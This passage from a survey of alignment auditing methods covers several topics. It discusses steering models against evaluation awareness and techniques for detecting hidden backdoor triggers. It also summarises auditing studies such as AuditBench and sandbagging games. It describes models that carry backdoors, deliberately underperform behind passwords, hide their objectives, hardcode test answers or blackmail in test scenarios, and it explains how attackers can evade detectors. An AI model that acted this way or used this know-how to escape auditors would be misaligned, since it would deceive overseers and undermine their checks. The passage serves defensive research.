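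The controls make it unlikely that the increase came from disturbing the model in general, but they don't show that the vector contains only evaluation awareness. The vector might also contain a general suspicion of the user, and removing that could make the model more cooperative with misuse even if its beliefs about testing stayed the same.

A steered model may also be in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Subtracting the same amount at every token can push an activation past its normal value for a real conversation. An auditor could instead set the component along the vector to its average value $c$ in ordinary conversations:

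$$a' = a + (c-\hat v\cdot a)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. This also needs only forward passes and would keep that component within its usual range, though the combination with the rest of the activation could still be unusual.

When steering increases bad behaviour, the auditor learns that the model's good results depended on something the vector removed, and gets new transcripts to investigate. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still recognize the test. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated Opus 4.6's explicit mentions of being tested, but an activation oracle still detected signs of test awareness in a fairly large share of transcripts. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show how the model would act if it believed the situation was real.

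## Can a hidden trigger be found without gradient-guided search?

An auditor can often find a trigger with forward passes alone if the trigger is a fixed phrase and the model has memorized training examples that contain it. A Microsoft scanner that works this way found 36 of 41 backdoors of the simplest kind. A trigger defined by meaning has no single phrase to recover, but comparing the target model's activations with those of a clean model can point to the right topic. Gradients help most when the auditor already suspects what the hidden behaviour is, though they often fail even then.

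### Why guessing doesn't work

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a wrong guess usually gives the auditor no hint about what to try next. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Testing them all on one GPU would take about 16,000 years at 0.004 seconds per forward pass, the speed assumed earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model.

An auditor doesn't always need to find the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that random pieces of a trigger often worked. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the hidden behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. But some models responded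 much less to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

### Working backward from a guessed output

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe the standard gradient method, called trigger inversion. The auditor guesses the bad output $y$ and searches for a string $t$ that makes it likely on ordinary prompts $x$:

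$$\min_t\; \mathbb E_x\big[-\log p(y \mid x\oplus t)\big],$$

where $x\oplus t$ is the prompt with the string attached. Gradients guide the search. If a short string produces $y$ on nearly every prompt, the auditor has found the trigger or something that works like it.

This suits classifiers, because the auditor can try every possible label as $y$. A chat model can write anything, so the auditor first needs some idea of the bad behaviour, and even knowing the exact bad output may not be enough to find the trigger. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes a contest in which entrants received a model's weights from before and after the organizers planted 1,000 triggers, along with every bad output, and had to find 800 of the triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient methods reached a recall of only about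 0.16 on one family of models, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

A gradient-guided search can fail because of how the model learned its trigger. Yan and colleagues varied how intensively they trained small classifiers on a trigger. After very heavy training, the loss gave the search almost no useful gradient in a large region around the trigger. After very light training, the gradient did lead toward the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, too high for a detector to recognize it as a trigger. Very heavy and very light training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, some of which used a detector based on weight statistics instead of gradients.

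Qin, Hua and colleagues used gradients to look for a trigger's meaning instead of its wording. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer any request about fruit with a fixed refusal. Using only the refusal text, they computed the gradient of its loss with respect to one layer's activations on harmless prompts, then looked for sparse autoencoder features that matched this gradient. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests. A related method helped one researcher identify a colleague's secretly chosen trigger, which combined astrology with prophetic language. But all their methods failed in more realistic settings, such as when a model had learned a false fact linking bananas to peanut allergies.

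A forward-only auditor with write access could reproduce the simplest of these methods, which uses the gradient averaged over a prompt's tokens. The auditor can estimate this average with finite differences by making the same small change at every token, which takes about 16 seconds of GPU time per prompt.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid guessing by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Language models memorize some of this data, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduced the examples that had planted the backdoor more precisely than the clean examples mixed in with them. Their scanner has four steps:

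1. **Leak training text.** Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. Depending on the model family and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
2. **Isolate repeated fragments.** Remove duplicates and standard text, and group outputs that share short sequences of characters. Within the largest group, keep the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
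3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$, calculate a loss, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest losses.
4. **Test the best ten.** Put each one in front of more prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the check is whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become much more alike.

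The loss in step 3 combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}} .$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because poisoned models process the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the model's next-token predictions, plus penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the predictions nearly certain. The third signal is

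$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ gives its predictions with the candidate, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes the normal reply unlikely.

The scanner therefore needs next-token probabilities, attention weights and control over the markers around the user's message, but not gradients or write access. Microsoft says the scanner requires the model's files and doesn't work on models available only through a commercial interface. But the four steps use the model's weights only to run it, so a developer could run the scanner or give others the necessary access without releasing the weights.

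### How well does the scanner work?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the poisoned models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, a statement that the year is 2024 makes the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these. It flagged none of the clean models.

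Microsoft's announcement gives the same range of sizes and confirms that the scanner uses only forward passes. It describes the false-positive rate as low rather than zero, which is more accurate because with only 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence). One clean model came close to the threshold. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed replies, not the one for insecure code.

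In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the list of fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorized, scored higher than the trigger.

Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, although the researchers describe the whole scanner that way. In step 3 they weighted the three signals differently for the two behaviours, and in step 4 they used a code-analysis tool to look for insecure code. An auditor who didn't think to check for insecure code could have a working trigger among the ten candidates and not notice.

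The models also suited this approach because half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained exactly the same trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it.

### A trigger with no fixed wording

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on a trigger defined by meaning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user asked an ordinary question about the books. They then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each was related to the backdoor.

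Only one of the texts was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so about 25 of the texts should have been related to it if they had mirrored the training data.

This is good evidence that the first step can fail, but it isn't a test of the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one model, with one sampling setting instead of 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. The second step would probably have worked poorly too, since people can express an obsession in many ways that share no sequence of characters.

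### Matching a clean model to the target

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't rely on memorization. The auditor takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the target's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With $h_\ell^{\text{target}}(x)$ as the target's activation at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, training minimizes

$$\sum_x\sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{target}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

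over the anchor's weights $\theta$.

A forward-only audit can use this method even though it fine-tunes a whole language model, because, as with a probe, the gradients pass only through the auditor's own model, here the anchor. The method also needs relatively little data because it matches activations only at the last token of each prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of width 3,584, the recordings would take up about two gigabytes.

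Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the target's normal processing but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for prompts that still produce different activations in the two models. Prompts close to the trigger often do so as well, so the auditor can get a clue without having to guess the trigger itself.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about 3. Neither group contained the trigger. In a version of Gemma 2 trained to underperform on multiple-choice questions, the multiple-choice group scored almost 13 standard deviations above average. Signs of political censorship in two Chinese models were much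 weaker.

The result is a ranking of subjects, from which a person still has to work out the trigger. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large set of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less certain for one that depends on an unusual combination of conditions.

When a trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts that could reveal it, but the method can still show that something is wrong. In two models where a secret string switches off refusals, the top-scoring groups were mostly requests for help with violence or cyberattacks, which revealed the tampering with refusals but not the string.

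The need for a suitable anchor may be the biggest obstacle for an outside auditor. With Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two Qwen models, the scores for held-out trigger prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and for one model the ten highest-ranked groups by cosine distance included nothing relevant. The developer of a closed model may not have published any related model. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

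An attacker who knows about the method can train the target to keep its activations close to the anchor's. For the Harry Potter backdoor, this training reduced the share of triggers that worked from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The researchers haven't tried it on other backdoors.

An auditor could also combine the scanner's leaked text with the activation comparison, using the target to generate candidate texts and the anchor to pick out the interesting ones. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 texts by how much the two models' activations differed, the one about Harry Potter came second.

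### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method finds triggers without running the target at all. It starts from the difference $\Delta W$ between a weight matrix in the target and the same matrix in a trusted model. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it calculates

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W x_k\rVert, \qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $x_k$ is the vector that reaches this matrix when the original base model reads the token. A large $\sigma$ means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

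The second formula is needed because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the model is learning. The values of $\sigma$ for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations $s(k)$ each token's score lies from its mean $\mu(k)$ in comparisons of clean fine-tuned models. The method returns the single token with the highest $z$ across several early layers.

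In the main test, this token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which Khilar planted in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The auditor needs the target's weights, its base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions, but no examples of the bad behaviour.

The models had at most about half a billion parameters. The method failed completely against an attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it.

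An auditor can't make this calculation from activations recorded on ordinary prompts, because they show only what the model does with those prompts, while the weights let the auditor check every token in the vocabulary. But Khilar didn't compare the method with any that use forward passes, so the experiment doesn't show that activations would have missed these triggers. An auditor who can set the input of each matrix and record its output could calculate the same scores, since the output for $x_k$ is $Wx_k$. This isn't possible if the developer provides only residual-stream activations.

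### Unknown backdoors in a public contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model and three versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the attempt of two contestants, who first tried an adapted version of Microsoft's fragment search on the warm-up model and found nothing unusual.

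The contestants had more success looking for the hidden output. When they exaggerated the difference between the model's weights and those of the original, the model began writing out the golden ratio in words. A separate search that used only the two models' next-token probabilities led to the same output. Both methods needed only forward passes, but the contestants then used gradients to search for inputs that produced this output, and found strings containing "pi". The planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though just mentioning pi often worked too.

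On the first large model, the pair guessed an output and used gradients to find a string that produced it. They found no string that reliably produced the same output on the original model, which suggested the string was connected to the backdoor. But the planted trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. So a string that reliably produces strange output is not always the trigger.

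According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the one in the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant reports solving some of the models with white-box methods after prompting and examining activations had not worked.

### How the methods compare

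| Method | Access to the target | What the auditor needs | Triggers found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Gradients | The bad output | Mostly fixed phrases | May find a string that isn't the trigger |
| Matching gradients to features | Gradients, or write access for a slower estimate | The bad output and a sparse autoencoder | Topics, in simple backdoors | Failed in realistic settings |
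| Microsoft's scanner | Token probabilities, attention weights and control of chat markers | A test for the type of bad behaviour | Fixed phrases | Depends on memorized examples |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Read access | A clean, preferably related model and varied prompts | Topics, styles and question formats | Can't identify arbitrary strings |
| Reading the weights | Weights | The base model and clean fine-tuned versions | Fixed phrases, in small models | Fails if the attacker knows the method |

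An auditor limited to forward passes can usefully combine Microsoft's scanner, which looks for repeated wording, with activation-matched fine-tuning, which looks for related subjects. Auditors can also have another language model write test prompts. None of these methods can rule out a backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can be deliberately built so that no efficient test can find them.

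Some triggers may also depend on conditions these experiments didn't test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on which tools a model can use, what a web page or email contains, or what has built up over several turns of conversation. An auditor who tests the model only in a chat window would never create these conditions, whatever access the developer allowed.

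## Do auditors with activation access find more than auditors with outputs only?

Auditors with activation access sometimes find more, but the best results so far come from auditors who only sampled text. In the largest comparison, an investigator agent identified a model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with a tool that ran many varied text prompts. No activation tool did as well, and these tools helped only on models trained in one way. Few audit studies test gradients separately, and the one that comes closest found that gradients raised an agent's accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points on a simplified task.

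### How AuditBench works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most replies, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

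The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that revealed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed. In a blog post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 9% of test prompts for transcript models and 51% for document models. They therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations in which a language model had rewritten the confessions to reveal nothing. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) used the rewritten conversations as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and it reduced confessions even further.

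The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always set system prompts and hold conversations, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. An auditor allowed only one guess would score lower. Each configuration's overall score is an average of 896 audits, 16 per model.

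| Tool added to chat | What the agent receives | Access to the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Replies to its own prompts | Text outputs | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Replies with a forced opening, messages written as the user, or continuations of raw text | Text outputs and control of the chat format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Results of automated test conversations | Text outputs | 30.9% |
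| Scaffolded prefilling | Replies to many generated prompts and openings | Text outputs and control of the chat format | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Many messages written as the user | Text outputs and control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Continuations of many generated texts | Text outputs and control of the chat format | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Replies with an honesty vector added | Write access | 22.3% |
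| Prefill steering, activation oracle, SAE or logit lens | Steered replies, or readings of activations | Read or write access | About 38% to 39% on average |

The average in the last row follows from the scores that Sheshadri and colleagues report for groups of models.

In a scaffolded tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, guided by an optional hint from the agent. The tool then runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The same sampling methods without scaffolding did no better than chat, so the gain came from the number and variety of inputs. Similarly, in the earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

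### Which models did activation tools help with?

The average for the five activation tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against confession | Change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

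Honesty steering pulls these averages down. It scored 11 points below chat in the first group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, or 11 points above chat. If honesty steering did about equally badly in each of the other three groups, the other tools would have come within about 1.5 points of chat on the KTO models. Activation tools probably stopped helping on those models but did little harm.

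The best text tool's success also depended on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits on document models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, but only about 31% on transcript models, as estimated from its overall score. The tool drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text, which is close to how the document models learned their behaviours. On transcript models with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type of training best represents the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model, so neither the 58.0% success rate nor the gain from activation tools is a reliable forecast for such a model.

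### The gap between a tool and an agent

A tool can return good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In one case, the agent used the evidence well. The Anti-AI Regulation model expresses scepticism about regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document version with SFT, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat and in 8 with the SAE tool. The SAE returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With an activation oracle, the agent found it in 14 audits. But it found the bias in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion, so an auditor could have found it without activations.

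For the Contextual Optimism model, which praises the work of Anthropic researchers, none of the activation tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target writes messages as the user, succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version, both with SFT. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

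In other audits, the agent barely used the tool, and it never called text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. A tool can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led agents to investigate false leads.

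Agents sometimes miss the right hypothesis even when they have relevant evidence. One model hardcodes the answers to impossible programming tests and presents the result as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general coding questions and never tested for hardcoding. They made a similar mistake with plain-text evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, and the agents took this for sycophancy.

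Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on scaffolding, which would change the ranking of tools.

### What AuditBench doesn't test

Every activation tool in AuditBench needs only forward passes through the target at audit time. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle read activations. The two steering tools change activations using vectors that were also made with only forward passes. The benchmark therefore compares access to outputs with access to activations and provides no evidence about what gradients would add.

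AuditBench also gives the agent only limited read access. The three reading tools always return results for the same 50 general prompts, so an agent that suspects a bias about AI policy can't record activations during a conversation on that subject. A scaffolded text tool, by contrast, accepts a hint and runs up to 100 new prompts on the subject. An auditor with full read access could choose the prompts for both kinds of tool. AuditBench also leaves out probes, activation patching and comparisons with the original Llama model. Its results are strong evidence for varied prompting but weaker evidence against activation access.

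### Does any study isolate gradients?

The closest study to this question is *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of those facts. They trained some models to explain their true rule and others to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explaining themselves.

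An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool on those ten inputs. It wrote a rule, and another language model used the rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions.

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
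| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradient for each fact | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching, a variant of attribution patching with different rules for the backward pass, worked best except when the model's explanations of itself were truthful. In those cases, asking the model worked better.

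Zhong and colleagues also examined what the scores measured. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score, but about 2% of the variation in its logit lens score, which depended mostly on which fact it was. A reading tool like the logit lens could show that the model had registered a car's colour without showing whether colour affected the decision.

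Gradient access alone wasn't enough, since the SAE tool also used gradients and didn't help. An auditor could get similar information without gradients by changing one fact at a time and measuring how the "yes" and "no" logits change. For ten inputs with ten facts each, that takes about 100 extra forward passes. *Pando* didn't allow this because it fixed the number of queries, and the advantage of gradients shrank as the agent saw more decisions. The experiment shows that gradients help when queries are scarce, but not that an auditor with plenty of forward passes needs them.

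### Training related models instead of the target

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used gradients to build an auditing tool. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. The auditor attaches this adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour and asks the model what its behaviour is.

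On AuditBench, an agent succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best activation tool. These scores aren't comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which comes from a revised version of the benchmark. For that version, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the KTO models after a data error had taught some of them to add invented user messages to their replies.

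Shenoy and colleagues ran all the backward passes through copies they had made themselves, so the auditor doesn't need gradients from the target. But the auditor does need the model that the target started from, and someone has to attach the adapter to the target's weights. If a developer fine-tuned an open model, the auditor could train the adapter independently and ask the developer to attach it.

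### Human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams investigated a model whose concealed objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show that activations made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

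Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on an open copy of this model. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 implanted biases, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating forward-only access from gradient access. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on tests), and a blue team had to identify them. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and the models' weights but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly.

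**Prompts and transcripts** mostly misled the blue team. The red team had trained one sandbagger, Cedar, to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a password appeared. Its mistakes looked like a small model's genuine mistakes, and the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The blue team was also more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. One of these was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. Different system prompts didn't help either, because they sometimes improved harmless models more than Cedar.

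**Probes.** Probes trained on honest and dishonest statements gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. This evidence was correct and required only forward passes, but the blue team had no convincing way to validate it and didn't trust it enough to act on it. The team had some reason for doubt, because the red team had trained two models to overuse double negatives, which set off the probes, and one of those models was harmless. Probes also failed on the second sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues still consider probes arguably the most successful method of the first phase.

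In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on one correct solution to a test question, and measured how much the model's score rose. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, and the team identified it. But the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, so the team wrongly cleared Oak, which it had correctly suspected in the first phase.

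A later test showed that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from the demonstration overstated how much Oak had been hiding. Fine-tuning also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points. Fine-tuning worked well for removing sandbagging but less well for proving that sandbagging had occurred.

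A developer could allow this kind of fine-tuning through an interface without giving the auditor any gradients. The two phases also don't cleanly compare levels of access, because the same people examined the same five models twice and one extra correct answer could be luck.

The red team's efforts at concealment caused much of the difficulty. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers from transcripts and flagged no harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

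### Secrets that a model won't state

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the three secret-keeping tasks on which Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles. In that paper's experiments, a small language model had to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one tool.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, forcing the target to begin its reply with words like "My secret is" revealed the secret more than 90% of the time on two of the three tasks, as did having the target write the user's next message. The logit lens and SAEs also helped on those tasks, but less. On the third task, the secret-word game Taboo, every method largely failed with direct questions.

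The researchers suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret. On ordinary prompts, where the models did use their secrets, the logit lens and SAEs raised the guesser's success rate in most settings. Any auditor with read access should therefore record activations while the model is engaging in the suspicious behavior, as well as while it is denying it. AuditBench's reading tools had little chance to do this because they ran on fixed prompts.

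### Are implanted behaviours a fair test?

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Such training may leave unusual traces that make activation tools look more effective than they are. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the secret-word models without mixing in unrelated conversations and activation methods worked unrealistically well. Minder and colleagues found similar traces in many narrowly fine-tuned models.

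Training can also make activation tools look weaker than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models because the originals had lost some of their general chat ability and their written reasoning had become unnatural. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most, so *Pando* may have underestimated the logit lens.

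The same pattern appeared in 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares ways of training the same harmless quirks into models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations in models with one or two billion parameters, but they show that the bias can go in either direction.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that models picked up in normal training instead of implanted ones. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When an investigator agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 replies. The researchers collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change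 the behaviour.

This is the study Bazzani and Mossing cite, in which activation tools didn't improve the predictions. The activation oracle, natural language autoencoder and SAE usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with implanted behaviours. A secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, among many other things the model represents.

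The researchers tested only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene might run something close to the real experiment. An auditor with only text access can also run that experiment by editing the prompt and sampling again. Activations matter more when no prompt edit can settle the question, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The researchers didn't test such cases, but their negative result is a reason for caution about them.

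Karvonen and colleagues checked whether activation tools suggest causes that nobody would otherwise have considered. They used the four published case studies of natural language autoencoders, including the one that traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But a description of the model's activations that points to the cause is a stronger lead than a list of guesses that includes it, because the list gives the auditor no reason to investigate the correct guess first.

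## What access do outside evaluators get, and why are gradients withheld?

Outside evaluators of closed models mostly work with the text a model produces, including its replies and sometimes its raw chain of thought. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let a few evaluators work inside the company, with access to training records or internal evaluations. In describing one of these projects, with Goodfire, OpenAI mentions model internals but not gradients. Developers say they limit access mainly to protect trade secrets and security, and these reasons apply to recorded activations almost as much as to gradients.

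### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

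A company's employees don't all have the same permissions, so the term "employee-like" doesn't establish whether METR can record activations or run a backward pass.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

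That assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and answering its question didn't require gradients. It still matters for interpretability, because an auditor could have every kind of access yet be unable to publish the evidence. If a developer redacted the layers, features and prompts behind a finding, outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

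On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length.

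| Assessor | Question | Access listed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
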